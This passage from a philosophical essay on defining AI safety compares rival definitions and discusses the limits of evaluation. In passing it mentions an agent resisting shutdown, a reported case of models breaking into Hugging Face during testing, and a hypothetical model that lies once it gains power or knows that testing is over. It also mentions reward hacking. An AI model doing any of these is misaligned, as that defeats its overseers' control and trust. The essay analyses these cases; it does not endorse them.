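| Habli | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unclear | No (security) | Yes |
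| Lin and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes | No (security) | No (security) | Yes |
| Khlaaf | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Security, unless it leads to harm | Yes |
| Soares | No | No | No | Only above the threshold | Only above the threshold | Only above the threshold |
| Do all accept it? | Divided | Divided | Divided | Divided | No plain "yes" | No plain "no" |

None of the six cases clearly falls within AI safety under every definition. Resisting shutdown comes closest, because no definition excludes it. The car crash is out of scope for anyone who thinks AI safety is only about catastrophe, though most people would probably give it as a textbook example of a safety problem.

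The definitions that plainly count the crash as a safety problem mostly count biased hiring and depression too, and those that reject any one of the three reject them all. So at least among these definitions, the disagreement about bias is largely about scale. The engineers' older list of harms, which covers only health, property and the environment, would instead have included the crash and excluded the biased software.

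The biological weapon case produces a different split. Lin and colleagues and Khlaaf both start from traditional engineering and want to keep safety apart from security, but they classify the case differently. Khlaaf treats it as safety because the harm runs from the system to the world, and explicitly classes probing a language model for harmful outputs as safety work. Lin and colleagues treat it as security because the user intends harm. Their scheme doesn't settle the case consistently, though. They define security as resistance to attacks on a system, and a user who asks a question and gets an answer hasn't attacked anything. They also list "avoiding generation of inherently harmful instructions" under safety in their summary of chatbot risks.

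A small change to the hiring case exposes a gap in the same scheme. Suppose an employer deliberately sets the software to reject older applicants. The harm is intended, so it falls outside Lin and colleagues' definition of safety. Nobody has breached the software's security either, because its owner is using it as designed. Khlaaf's definition covers this case because it counts harm that follows from a system's purpose as a safety problem.

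Under the Safety Conception, whether protecting model weights from theft counts as AI safety research depends on the reason for protecting them. Keeping them from terrorists would count, but the same work done to protect a company's investment would not.

Andrew Ng, a machine-learning researcher and teacher, would object to some of these questions. In *The Difference Between “AI Safety” and “Responsible AI”* (2025), Ng argues that AI as a technology is neither safe nor unsafe, and compares "AI safety" to the "obviously flawed notion of 'laptop safety'". A laptop does harm only when someone uses it badly. Ng contrasts it with a badly built aeroplane, which is dangerous even with a skilled and attentive pilot. The laptop comparison suits the biological weapon fairly well, but an agent that refuses to switch off for careful operators looks much more like the aeroplane by Ng's own test.

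### No shared definition

So it is true that people don't share a definition, and they disagree about more than wording. Two people using definitions from different rows of the table could fund different projects and disagree about whether the same chatbot is safe.

Researchers do share definitions within smaller groups. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI*, a May 2026 survey of research on AI agents, adopts Lin and colleagues' definition of safety. It adds that an agent can behave unsafely even if the model inside it is well aligned, because its memory or the tools it uses can cause problems. *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) starts from the ISO/IEC definition and concludes that much of what developers call safety is security. It criticizes companies' "frontier safety frameworks", the policies that set out how they will handle dangerous abilities in their most advanced models. It argues that keeping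 a model inside limits chosen by its developer is not evidence that the risk from the whole deployed system is acceptable.

Specialists in the neighbouring field of AI security see unclear terminology as a problem, but not as their top priority. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, July 2026) sets out an agenda for that field, based on interviews with senior experts, a workshop where 14 participants scored possible priorities for importance, and seven more experts' ratings of how hard each would be to carry out. "Clarify language through a standard taxonomy" came ninth for cost-effectiveness, which weighs a project's importance against the effort it needs and the attention it already gets. It didn't make the top ten for importance, where a national strategy to deter the theft or sabotage of AI came first. With so few people voting, the exact rank doesn't mean much.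 Still, the result is sensible, because agreeing on terms is useful and takes little effort, but stopping a foreign government from stealing a model is more important.

The proposed taxonomy would cover how AI security relates to AI safety, alignment and control. Gekker and colleagues suggest a public glossary that records rival meanings, workshops between research communities, surveys of how people use the terms, and a review of ambiguous wording in laws. They also warn that standardising too early "can suppress valuable diversity in approaches and thinking", and that some differences over terms reflect real disagreements that a glossary can only record. The table includes both differences in wording and real disagreements. A glossary could stop readers of Khlaaf and readers of Lin and colleagues from misunderstanding each other about biological weapons, but it could not resolve a disagreement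 about whether a biased hiring tool deserves as much attention as a possible extinction.

Replacing "safety" with "security", as the British government did, wouldn't solve the problem, because researchers also disagree about where one ends and the other begins. Gekker and colleagues define AI security to include containing "potentially malicious AI agents", which covers an agent that resists shutdown, but Lin and colleagues put shutdown mechanisms and power-seeking machines under safety.

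Researchers can agree on a lot without a common definition of AI safety. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) sets out where researchers from around the world agree on what to study next. It is easier to agree on a list of tasks than on the field's scope, because people can back the same project for different reasons. Someone who fears extinction and someone who wants fairer hiring software may both want to know how a model reaches its decisions.

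### Clear to the person using it

Some individuals do have a clear definition of AI safety. Lin and colleagues can explain why they classify stolen weights under security, and Soares's threshold is precise. People can also know what they mean without writing a paper on definitions. Windows on Theory's *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025), a blog post on technical research, first defines the term broadly as "making sure that nothing bad happens" as a result of training or deploying a model. It then states that its own subject is narrower: technical means of preventing large-scale harm.

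A weaker claim, that many people who use the term have no clear definition in mind, could well be true. Nerlich reports that politicians at the Seoul summit promised to "forge a common understanding of AI safety", which suggests they didn't already have one. Nerlich found Wikipedia's definition sensible but got lost when trying to apply it to trains, medicine, finance and chatbots at once. And if Harding and Kirk-Giannini are right that the field's operative concept differs from its manifest one, some researchers don't apply the definition they would give. The surveys that Gekker and colleagues propose could show how common this is, especially if respondents each gave a definition and then judged cases like the six above.

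Hard cases don't prove that a speaker is confused. People who use the word "vehicle" perfectly well may hesitate over a skateboard. So people could know what "AI safety" means even though Habli's account gives no clear answer on the biological weapon, and the Engineering Conception gives almost none until somebody says what methods a project uses.

### Telling whether a system is safe

Testers can often tell that a system is unsafe. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (July 2026) reported that OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during safety testing and without human direction. Under every definition of a safe system in the table except Soares's, an intrusion like that would count against the models if it put people or property at risk. People could see that something had gone wrong without first settling the scope of AI safety.

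It's much harder to show that a system is safe. In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute explain that tests can establish a lower bound on a model's abilities. If testers get a model to break into a computer, they know it can. If they try and fail, the model may be unable to do it, or they may not have found the right instructions. Tests therefore can't establish the upper bound needed to rule out the danger. Barnett and Thiergart still think testers can assess some risks of misuse with enough effort, but they are more pessimistic about risks from AI that acts on its own.

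Testing AI models has become harder since Henshall's article. Axios describes rising computing costs, models whose abilities are harder to measure, and testers who say they get far less time with a model before its release. *The perilous state of frontier AI* reports that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tried and failed in June 2026 to measure how long GPT-5.6 Sol could work on software tasks without help. It also cites the *International AI Safety Report*'s conclusion that the gap between what models can do and what anyone can verify as safe keeps widening.

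Scientific American's argument is meant to show that no amount of time or money would help. A model might have learned the rule "tell humans the truth", or it might have learned to tell the truth until it gains power over humanity, at midnight on 1 January 2026, and then to lie for its own ends. No test before that date can distinguish the two rules, because the results would fit both equally well. The date has now passed, but the same argument works with a later one.

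The argument is valid, but it applies to everything. All the evidence that a bridge is safe also fits the hypothesis that it will collapse next Tuesday. Engineers dismiss that hypothesis because they understand steel, and steel has no mechanism for failing on a set date. People understand the inside of a language model far less well, and a capable model might behave differently once it works out that a test is over. This worry is real, but it depends on how particular models work, and evidence can increase or reduce it. The argument rules out certainty, which the engineers' definition never required. Habli says that freedom from unacceptable risk is rarely if ever certain, and that specialists state how confident they are and why.

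How confident assessors can be that a system is safe depends on what they are judging. Khlaaf borrows a term from the car industry, "operational design domain", for the conditions in which a system is meant to work. Evidence that a self-driving car is safe on a motorway in clear weather does little to show that it is safe on city streets in the rain. Aviation authorities likewise certify a particular design against particular requirements, not vehicles in general. Khlaaf would have assessors examine an AI model separately for each intended use, and thinks it unproductive to begin by evaluating a general-purpose model for every conceivable task. Habli considers this kind of risk analysis challenging but feasible for AI built to do one thing.

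CFG's *We have no Science of safe AI Report*, from a European think tank, recommends nearly the opposite, basing safety standards on a model's capabilities instead of its specific uses, because the same model may operate in many high-stakes settings at once. Both positions have a point, since a hospital can test the one task it wants a model to do, but a company that releases the model to millions of people can't list what they will ask of it, and stolen weights have no intended use. Even for a single use, Khlaaf's method leaves a hard problem unsolved. The designers of a machine-learning model decide how it learns but not what it learns, so they can't work out the probability of a failure from the design.

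Testing an AI system can be useful without an agreed standard for safety. A team that finds a chatbot encouraging suicide has learned something important, whether or not anyone has decided how many such replies are tolerable. *Systems that cannot be unsafe cannot be safe* says that verifying a model's safety is "meaningless" without a standard for it, ideally one that people agree is sufficient for a specific application. This is right for a certificate that reads only "safe", because there would be no agreed threshold for using the word, but it's too strong for testing in general. Einarsson, Azzo and Hammond, in *Toward a Safety Science in Artificial Intelligence*, call safety in AI "a nebulous concept" and want to define it first, but their plan starts by identifying the harms that different systems may cause. The next steps are to map, measure, remedy and finally prevent them.

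The claim that nobody can tell whether an AI system is safe is exaggerated. People can recognise many unsafe systems, and they can sometimes build a reasonable case that a narrow system's risk is acceptable in known conditions. For a powerful general-purpose model that anyone can use, the claim is nearly true. Agreeing on a definition wouldn't change that by itself. Soares's threshold is the most exact definition in the table, but nobody knows how to measure whether an AGI's chance of killing a billion people is 40 or 60 percent.

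## Can argument alone settle on a good definition?

Habli begins the case for defining safety first by warning that "swift and sustained progress is unlikely to emerge" until people share an understanding of what it means to use AI safely. Habli never argues for this premise directly, but the paper's remarks on engineering suggest a case for it. Safety engineers work from requirements they can test, but developers of machine-learning systems often lack such requirements because what people want from the system is too vague to build to. If a hospital's managers, its doctors and the supplier of its diagnostic software disagree about what would make the software safe, they can't write the missing requirement, and no test result will settle their disagreement. Patients need to share the understanding too, since Habli wants the people who bear a risk to help decide whether it is acceptable.

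This case is strong for one product in one hospital but weaker for a whole field, which can at least grow without a shared definition. *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) classified 69,290 papers from ten leading AI conferences and found that safety research rose from 0.5 percent of accepted papers in 2020 to 6.4 percent in 2025. But more papers don't necessarily mean safer systems, so Habli could accept these figures and keep the premise.

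People who define safety differently can also agree on some things about it. Participants at a workshop held for the US National Science Foundation offered several definitions but all thought that safety depends on context, according to the *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025). A robot that spills water in a laboratory does less harm than one that spills it in the home of somebody who needs care. But this agreement is thin. Habli complains that the usual answer to what it means for AI to be safe is "it depends".

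Agreeing on the wording of a definition may not settle the scope of AI safety either. Habli's definition, which refers to "unacceptable risk of harm", has the same wording in the March 2024 draft and the version published in 2025. Habli wrote in the draft that AI safety should consider harms "from social bias to physical accidents", but wrote in the published version that bias, misinformation and threats to democracy matter "regardless of whether they fall within the scope of AI safety". The scope went from broad to undecided without a change in the definition because the scope depends on what counts as "harm".

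### What a concept is for

Harding and Kirk-Giannini give a much fuller argument than Habli, and theirs is about the field of AI safety rather than safe systems. They use conceptual engineering to defend the Safety Conception, which counts any research aimed at preventing or reducing harm from AI as AI safety. They quote the philosopher Herman Cappelen, who describes conceptual engineering as "assessing and improving our representational devices". A conceptual engineer asks which concept people would do best to have, and may recommend one that nobody uses yet.

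"Best" needs a standard. Sometimes the standard is how much a concept explains. Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued in 1998 for a concept of the mind that extends beyond the brain, partly because it groups together things that work in the same way. Sometimes the standard is practical, as in Haslanger's ameliorative projects. Harding and Kirk-Giannini apply both standards. They want a concept of AI safety that

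- explains what makes the field's typical research programmes parts of one field, and
- helps to reduce the harm that AI systems cause.

They think a concept affects people through funding and advice to governments, rather than hurting anyone directly.

They begin with what the Safety Conception can explain. Some AI safety researchers ask the philosophical question of whether any intelligent agent would have reasons to seek power. Others write software that detects unusual inputs to a model. It isn't obvious why both groups belong in the same field. According to the Safety Conception, they do because both are trying to prevent harm from AI.

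The Catastrophic Conception, which restricts the field to catastrophic harm from future systems, does worse by this standard. Most technical safety work consists of experiments on existing models, and methods such as interpretability (working out how a model computes its answers) are useful against both large and small harms. Harding and Kirk-Giannini also point out that a language model produces both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because its training data contained both. A definition that includes only one of these in the field hides their common cause. The Engineering Conception, which requires the methods of safety engineering, would exclude the field's philosophers.

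They then argue more generally that any narrower definition would break up research that belongs together, while any broader one would let in projects that don't aim to reduce harm and leave the field with nothing to unify it. The claim about broader definitions is hasty. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, use "responsible AI" for all efforts to make AI safe, ethical and good for society, which is broader than harm reduction but still a unifying aim.

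Defining a field by its aims is also difficult. Harding and Kirk-Giannini object that under the Catastrophic Conception, two papers could report similar experiments on current models, yet only the one whose authors discussed future systems would count as AI safety. They call this gatekeeping. Their own Safety Conception is broader but has a similar problem. If two teams run the same experiment, one to prevent harm and the other out of curiosity about neural networks, only the first is doing AI safety research. Authors can still qualify by stating the right aim in their introductions.

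### Three imagined communities

For the practical standard, Harding and Kirk-Giannini compare three imaginary research communities. In the Safe Scenario, the community ranks projects only by how much harm it expects them to prevent, and governments consult experts according to how much they know about preventing it. In the Catastrophic Scenario, only catastrophic harm from future systems counts. In the Engineering Scenario, all harm counts, but researchers must use engineering methods.

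They argue that the Safe Scenario would prevent the most harm, because the communities in the other two scenarios reject some good projects before looking at their merits. They also raise more specific worries about the Catastrophic Scenario, whose community cares only about future systems. Work on existing systems is easier to do and check, but this community could value it only by assuming that lessons from today's models will carry over. It would also hear less from people who study how technology works in society, who might have useful ideas about catastrophes too. And developers could talk about distant dangers while resisting rules on their current products.

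It follows from Harding and Kirk-Giannini's argument that conferences and journals should publish research on social harms alongside research on catastrophic ones, and that people should found new ones if the existing ones can't. Researchers who study toxic output should follow work on interpretability, and those who study deception by AI should draw on what others know about misinformation. AI companies shouldn't have separate ethics and safety teams. Funders should be willing to pay for work that never mentions catastrophe. Harding and Kirk-Giannini expect many readers to find this advice obviously sensible.

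### When a longer list is worse

The central comparison has some simple mathematics behind it, though they don't put it this way. Let *v*(*p*) be the harm that a project *p* would prevent, let *S* be the list of all projects that aim to reduce harm from AI, and let *C* be the shorter list of those about catastrophe. Then

max of *v*(*p*) over *S* ≥ max of *v*(*p*) over *C*

because every project on the short list is also on the long one. The same goes for a budget that pays for several projects, since the wide community could always buy whatever the narrow one would have bought. If the community knows *v*(*p*) for every project, and finding it out costs nothing, Harding and Kirk-Giannini are right and there is nothing more to discuss.

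Real funders have to guess. Suppose a funder can pay for one project. Its reviewers understand one candidate well and know that it would prevent 10 units of harm. Five unfamiliar candidates would each prevent 4 units, but they are hard to judge, so the reviewers rate each of them at 12 with a probability of one in five, and otherwise at 2. These ratings are right on average:

0.2 × 12 + 0.8 × 2 = 4

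But the funder picks the highest rating. The chance that at least one of the five is mistakenly rated 12 is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67 percent, and whenever that happens the funder chooses a project worth 4 over the one worth 10.

| Projects the funder will consider | Harm prevented, on average |
|---|---|
| Only the familiar one | 10 |
| All six | 0.67 × 4 + 0.33 × 10 ≈ 6 |
| Only the five unfamiliar ones | 4 |

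So a longer list can lead to a worse choice, but this doesn't show that the Catastrophic Conception is the better definition. If work on existing systems is easier to assess, as Harding and Kirk-Giannini say, the catastrophic projects are probably the unfamiliar ones, and a community that considers only those is in the bottom row. The example counts against their more general claim that any other way of setting priorities would be less effective. Taken at face value, the example would favour a field restricted to harms that people can already measure, which hardly anyone in this debate wants.

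A funder could avoid the trap by discounting ratings it has reason to distrust. If it knew how often a rating of 12 was a mistake, it would stick with the familiar project and get 10 units, however many other projects were on the list. The outcome then depends on how well the funder knows its own weaknesses, which a definition of AI safety can't improve.

Attention is limited as well. Suppose a researcher works 40 hours a week and needs 10 of them to keep up with one body of literature. Someone who follows one literature has 30 hours left for research, and someone who follows two has 20. The second researcher has to find projects that prevent one and a half times as much harm per hour just to break even:

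30 × 1 = 20 × 1.5

Harding and Kirk-Giannini would presumably answer that mixing fields produces ideas good enough to be worth the extra reading. They may be right, but this is an empirical question, and they offer a plausible guess without data. In any case, the extra reading is a stronger objection to their advice than to their definition, because people in a broad field can specialise. Cardiologists and oncologists all practise medicine, and nobody expects them to read all of each other's journals.

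The comparison of the three scenarios has a more basic weakness, because Harding and Kirk-Giannini stipulate that people in the Safe Scenario rank projects by merit. A definition of the field determines which projects are eligible for funding, but funders choose among them. A community could accept the Safety Conception and still choose projects by fashion rather than merit.

The story also leaves out other fields. If a community that studies only catastrophes turns down a project on biased hiring software, somebody else may fund it, since AI ethics has its own conferences and grants. The total harm that all these communities prevent is what matters. Two narrow fields that each do their work well could prevent more harm than one broad field, or they could leave gaps that neither notices.

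Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh doubt that the AI safety and AI ethics communities could merge, and aren't sure they should, since separate communities can pursue independent lines of inquiry. But they warn that both communities may overlook important problems, and that each may repeat work the other has already done. They recommend joint work on specific problems the two share, such as opaque models and weak governance.

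### Merit on whose scale?

Harding and Kirk-Giannini anticipate the objection that a broad field would neglect catastrophes. They reply that work on catastrophes would lose only its automatic priority. A community that ranks work by merit will still put it first if it prevents more harm than other work, and if it doesn't, it shouldn't come first. They add in a parenthesis that they suspect it doesn't prevent more harm.

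The reply is logically sound, but the parenthesis may explain why it doesn't reassure everybody. The two people asking researchers who fear extinction to enter a fair contest expect those researchers to lose.

It is also unclear what the contest would measure. Suppose one project would lower the chance of human extinction by one in a million, and another would certainly save 10,000 people from errors in medical software. With 8 billion people alive, the first project prevents 8,000 deaths in expectation, so the second wins. Now suppose that 800 billion people would live in the future if humanity survived, and count the loss of each future life as a death. The first project then prevents the equivalent of more than 800,000 deaths and wins. But some philosophers deny that a person who never exists has been harmed. Two communities could therefore accept the Safety Conception, agree on every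 fact about AI and still rank these projects differently.

Comparing harms is hard even among people alive now. *Quantifying Harm* (2022) observes that the obvious method, adding up the harm to each person, assumes that a unit of harm should count the same whoever suffers it.

Silva distrusts the people who would do the ranking. Silva draws on the theorist Sylvia Wynter, who argues that modern Western thought treats one kind of person, the wealthy white Western man, as if he were humanity in general. Silva concludes that the scope of AI safety determines whose harm counts as catastrophe and whose as mere bias. On this view, anti-Black racism is itself catastrophic, given its part in slavery and colonialism, so even someone who accepted the Catastrophic Conception should put it at the centre of the field. If Silva is right, reviewers would consistently underrate harms to the same people, rather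 than make random mistakes as in the example with six projects, and a longer list of eligible projects wouldn't correct that.

### Harm compared with what?

The Safety Conception also takes the word "harm" for granted. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, describe a way to define it formally, so that a computer could check a system's behaviour against the definition. They start with a causal model, a diagram of variables with arrows from causes to effects and equations for how each cause works. They give each outcome a utility, a score for how desirable it is, with 1 for the best. To judge whether an event has caused harm, they use a "default utility", the score that would be normal in that situation, as the reference point.

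Suppose a lonely man scores 0.4 without a chatbot and 0.5 with one, and would have scored 0.7 if he had gone out and made friends. The chatbot has helped him if the default is 0.4 but harmed him if it is 0.7. Dalrymple and colleagues say that the default depends on context, so the formula doesn't settle whether the chatbot is harmful, though it helps somewhat by showing people what they are arguing about.

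Harding and Kirk-Giannini don't try to define harm. They say in a footnote that AI safety research takes it for granted that a given outcome is harmful and that, with enough information, people could measure whether it has happened. Work that questions either assumption often falls outside the field. Scholars disagree about whether fairness is measurable. If it isn't, some research on fair algorithms might not count as AI safety, even under a definition designed to include it.

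They also accept that questions of power, legitimacy and justice partly fall outside harm reduction. Yet they list "private concentration of power and resources" among the topics that clearly belong to AI safety. The two statements are compatible if the field includes research on how a powerful company might hurt people, but not research on whether it has any right to that power. Their example of work on power and legitimacy is by Seth Lazar. He and Alondra Nelson had argued in 2023 that making AI safe means protecting justice and democracy, so he might not be satisfied with a field that leaves out the second kind of research.

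Others have started from different purposes and argued for a different boundary. In *Risk of What?*, Fearnley, Cairns, Habli and colleagues (2025) argue that safety assessments of AI should cover physical and psychological harm but leave out systemic harm, such as discrimination across a society or the erosion of democracy. Their main reason is that the usual methods of identifying and estimating risks can't deal with systemic harms, because these develop slowly and depend on politics, culture and the economy as much as on any one machine.

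They show that psychological harm is more manageable with a bow-tie diagram, a standard tool of safety engineers. The assessor writes an unwanted event in the middle, such as a chatbot producing abusive text. Causes go on the left, such as developers not monitoring the system closely enough, and consequences go on the right, such as minor or major psychological harm. Measures to prevent the event, like more testing by people who try to provoke the chatbot, go between the causes and the event. Measures to limit the damage, like a cap on how much a user can interact with the system, go between the event and its consequences. Such a diagram would be hard to draw for the decline of democracy.

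Fearnley and colleagues count even passing frustration and sadness as psychological harm. A chatbot that annoys people can still be safe on their account, because they consider a system unsafe only if it poses an *unacceptable* risk of harm. They would call a system "ethical AI" if it also avoided social, political and economic harms.

Part of the conflict with Harding and Kirk-Giannini comes from treating a safety assessment and a research field as the same thing. Someone could leave democracy out of a chatbot's safety assessment and still want AI safety researchers to study it. The rest of the conflict depends on what the definition is for. If it is meant to tell assessors what to check, it should cover what they can check. If it is meant to direct research money towards preventing harm, the lack of a good method may be a reason to include a problem, because research could help there. Argument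 can show which definition serves a given purpose, but the people who disagree about the scope of AI safety mostly disagree about the purpose as well.

### If nobody adopts it

Harding and Kirk-Giannini's article came out in *Philosophical Studies* in 2025, and direct replies are hard to find. The closest is a paper on concept creep by Fearnley and Habli, who agree that a field's boundaries affect funding and influence but decline to defend a definition of their own. They think even an imperfect distinction between AI safety and its neighbouring fields might be worth keeping. They also say that the scope of safety is "inherently political", which suggests that the better argument may not determine which definition the field adopts.

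Researchers had not adopted the Safety Conception by the time it appeared in print. Of the 2,182 papers that Silva classed as safety research, eight mentioned race. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because Silva deliberately gave the language models that sorted the papers a narrow definition of safety, under which discrimination counted as ethics. Silva also found, in a result that depends less on the sorting, that only three of the 254 papers that focused on race, from any of the fields, described racial harm in terms of safety.

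Safety and ethics researchers seldom write papers together either. Roytburg (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, found that more than 80 percent of collaborations stay within one community, and that the links between the two depend on a handful of people. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh had a language model classify about 3,500 papers from both fields, and it labeled 95.4 percent "disengaged" from the other field. The label is a little unfair, since a paper on detecting unusual inputs has no particular reason to discuss AI ethics, and leaving ethics out may not reflect a refusal to engage.

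These studies mostly cover papers written before Harding and Kirk-Giannini's article was available, so they can't show that researchers considered the argument and rejected it. They do show how much would have to change, among AI companies as well as researchers. In *What is Safety?*, Zou, Lima and De (2026) analysed what leading AI companies publish about safety and concluded that the companies describe it in ways that strengthen their own legitimacy. According to Silva, most developers' safety frameworks deal with weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and set no threshold at which discrimination would require the company to act. The exceptions include Nvidia, whose framework covers "unlawful discrimination at scale", and Cohere, whose framework covers discriminatory outcomes in ordinary use.

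This argument suffers more than most arguments in philosophy if people don't adopt its conclusion. Harding and Kirk-Giannini recommend the Safety Conception partly because of its effects on funding and policy, and it has those effects only if funders and policymakers use it. If only half of them do, the result could be worse than before, because "AI safety research" would mean different things in different grant programmes.

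Their comparison also leaves out how outsiders would react to a broader field. If opponents did use the field's association with "wokeness" to dismiss fears of extinction, as Krueger thinks, a broad definition can make some harms harder to prevent. Someone who judges concepts by how much harm they prevent has to count that against the definition.

The practical advice is more likely to be adopted than the definition. A company can merge its ethics and safety teams without agreeing with other companies on what "ethics" and "safety" mean, and a conference can invite papers on both kinds of harm. A funder persuaded by Harding and Kirk-Giannini could open its grants to research on biased software without calling that research AI safety.

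## Can people study something they have not defined?

Habli worried about progress without a shared definition, and Plato raised a more extreme worry in the *Meno*, a dialogue about virtue. Meno offers Socrates some examples, such as running a city or a household well. Socrates complains that he asked for one virtue and got a swarm, and he asks what the examples have in common. After several definitions fail, Socrates proposes that they keep looking, and Meno asks, "How will you aim to search for something you do not know at all?" (quoted in Haslanger, *Meno and the Paradox of Inquiry*). Socrates turns the question into a dilemma. People who know what a thing is don't need to search for it, and people who don't know can't search for it, because they don't know what to look for.

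Socrates answers with a demonstration. He draws a square with two-foot sides, which has an area of four square feet, and asks a slave boy who has never studied geometry how long the sides of a square twice as big would be. The boy says four feet, but that square would have an area of sixteen. He tries three, which gives nine. After some heavy prompting he accepts the diagonal of the original square, which gives

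(2√2)² = 8

Socrates concludes that the boy's soul is remembering what it knew before birth. A simpler explanation is that the boy could work out areas, so he could tell an answer was wrong before he had the right one.

Like the boy in Plato's *Meno*, safety testers can reject some answers without having the right one. They know that a chatbot that encourages suicide isn't safe. But the boy had an exact description of what he wanted, a square of eight square feet, and lacked only the length of its side. Someone looking for a definition has no such description and can test a proposed definition against little except examples, which Socrates had refused to accept from Meno.

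### Examples before definitions

In 1966 the philosopher Peter Geach accused Plato's Socrates of a fallacy. According to Wolfsdorf, in *The Socratic Fallacy and the Epistemological Priority of Definitional Knowledge*, Geach attributed two claims to him:

- if you know that you are applying a word correctly, you must be able to give a general criterion for applying it;
- it is no use trying to arrive at the word's meaning by giving examples.

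Anyone who believes that we can't recognise an example of something without a definition, and that we can't use examples to find a definition, is stuck. Geach replied that "we know heaps of things" without being able to define the words we would use to state them. For example, most people can recognise a chair but would struggle to define one.

*Plato and the "Socratic Fallacy"* defends Socrates by arguing that, for Plato, people who know something must be able to explain it, so someone could correctly believe that an act is virtuous without yet knowing that it is. On this reading, people without a definition can't know that their examples are genuine, but they can still work from examples they believe to be genuine. This defense may work for Plato, but it doesn't help anyone who wants to define AI safety before doing any research on it, because researchers with good reasons to believe their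 examples are genuine can proceed without a definition.

Habli doesn't commit the fallacy, because saying that a field will progress slowly without a shared definition doesn't imply that nobody in it knows anything. The blunter claim that verifying a model's safety is "meaningless" without a standard is closer to the fallacy.

Geach's objection has less force when people disagree about the examples. He was writing about the *Euthyphro*, in which Euthyphro is prosecuting his own father over the death of a labourer. Euthyphro is certain that this is pious and his relatives are certain that it isn't, so it is reasonable to ask for a criterion. Socrates also observes that people can settle disagreements about number by counting and about weight by using scales, but that disagreements about what is just or good make them enemies. Hardly anyone needs a criterion to see that a chatbot shouldn't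 encourage suicide, but people disagree about whether biased hiring software is a safety problem, much as Euthyphro and his relatives disagreed about the lawsuit.

### Water before chemistry

In the 1970s Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam explained how some words can work without a definition. People talked about water for thousands of years before anyone knew any chemistry. On an older philosophical view, they used the word for whatever fitted a description, such as a clear, tasteless liquid that quenches thirst. On Kripke and Putnam's view, they used it for the stuff in their rivers and wells and for anything else of the same kind, whatever that kind turned out to be. Roughly:

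x is water if and only if x has the same underlying nature as most of these samples

Putnam imagined a distant planet whose lakes contain a liquid that looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical composition. A visitor from Earth in 1750 would have called it water and, according to Putnam, would have been wrong, even though nobody at the time could have shown it. People can also be wrong about which things belong to the same kind. *Defining 'Life'* (Cleland and Chyba, 2002) mentions a seventeenth-century debate over whether bats are birds, as well as the case of jade, which turned out to be two different minerals.

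The samples let people keep studying the same thing while their theories change. Cleland (2022) points out in *Why the term 'life' is important to research in astrobiology* that alchemists thought water was an indivisible element. They were wrong, but they were studying the same substance that chemists now explain. This is a good answer to Meno, because researchers who have a sample of something can know what to look for.

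Even "H₂O" doesn't define the everyday word "water", since what people call water in a stream or an ocean contains many other things. *Why astrobiologists should NOT get rid of the term 'life'* (Cleland, 2022) argues that no term like "water" can be defined, but that scientists can still use such terms perfectly well.

Cleland and Chyba compare trying to define life to trying to define water before anyone had a theory of molecules. Proposed definitions of life run into counterexamples. A definition based on metabolism has trouble excluding fire. One popular definition requires a "chemical system capable of undergoing Darwinian evolution", but mules are alive even though they are sterile. A probe looking for life on another planet might also have to wait a very long time to see anything evolve. In a later chapter, quoted by the University of Colorado, Cleland and Chyba say that the question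 of what life is requires "not a definition but a general theory of the nature of living systems". Alvarado (2023), in *¿Es la vida una clase natural?*, reports that Cleland considers searching for a definition worse than useless, because it could make scientists overlook the work of building that theory.

People who build space probes can't wait for the theory, though. In 1976, two Viking landers looked for life on Mars. The head of the biology team later said that one experiment's result would "almost certainly" have counted as presumptive evidence of life if there had been no other data. But another instrument found no organic molecules, and most scientists decided that the first result had a chemical explanation. The second instrument wasn't designed to detect life. Scientists used it that way by assuming that life requires detectable organic molecules, and later work suggested that it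 could have missed about a million bacterial cells in each gram of soil. Cleland and Chyba tell this story themselves, but it slightly weakens their argument because it suggests that scientists without an official definition may use one that nobody has examined.

### Does safety have a hidden nature?

Cleland and Chyba's comparison works only if life is a natural kind, a category that exists independently of how people classify things. They admit that it may not be, in which case defining it would be "no more than linguistic choice". Research could not then show the definition to be wrong, just as it could not show that some bachelors are married.

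Safety is a mixture. If it means freedom from unacceptable risk, then

a system is safe in a given use when its risk ≤ the risk people should tolerate

Whether a liquid is water is a factual question, but calling a chatbot safe involves a value judgment. If two jars contain the same liquid, either both contain water or neither does. But suppose two countries use identical chatbots, with identical effects on identical users, and one country tolerates less risk. Regulators could call the chatbot safe in one country and unsafe in the other, and no study of the chatbots would show which regulator was right.

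Some philosophers would reply that values may have a hidden nature too. Richard Boyd argued in 1988 that "good" may refer to a real property that regulates how people use the word, much as water regulates the use of "water". "Acceptable" might work in the same way. Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons answered with a moral version of Putnam's planet, where a different property regulates the use of "good". We would think that its inhabitants disagreed with us about what is good, whereas we conclude that people who call XYZ "water" are talking about something else. The same seems true of "acceptable". If another country tolerated far more harm from chatbots, its critics would argue that it tolerated too much, rather than conclude that its word for "acceptable" had a different meaning. And even if Boyd is right, regulators have no laboratory test for acceptability.

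The account based on samples does fit some of the factual part. Roytburg traces much of AI safety's technical agenda to five problems in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. One of these is reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score without doing what its designers wanted. Researchers can collect examples, give them a name and look for the mechanism behind them. They may find one mechanism, or they may find more than one kind of thing under the same name, as happened with jade. Either way, they will have learned something they could not have learned from a definition beforehand.

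This won't work for harm in general. A car crash, a leaked medical record and a user's delusion have no common mechanism to discover, and someone has to decide which of them to include in the estimate of risk, so the left side of the inequality also involves value judgments.

### Families and gaps

Other philosophers thought that many useful words will never have a final definition. Ludwig Wittgenstein asked what all games have in common, and told readers to look at actual games before insisting that they must share something. A child throwing a ball at a wall doesn't win anything, and some card games need only luck, so neither winning nor skill is common to all games. Wittgenstein found overlapping similarities, like those between members of a family, some of whom share a nose and others a way of walking.

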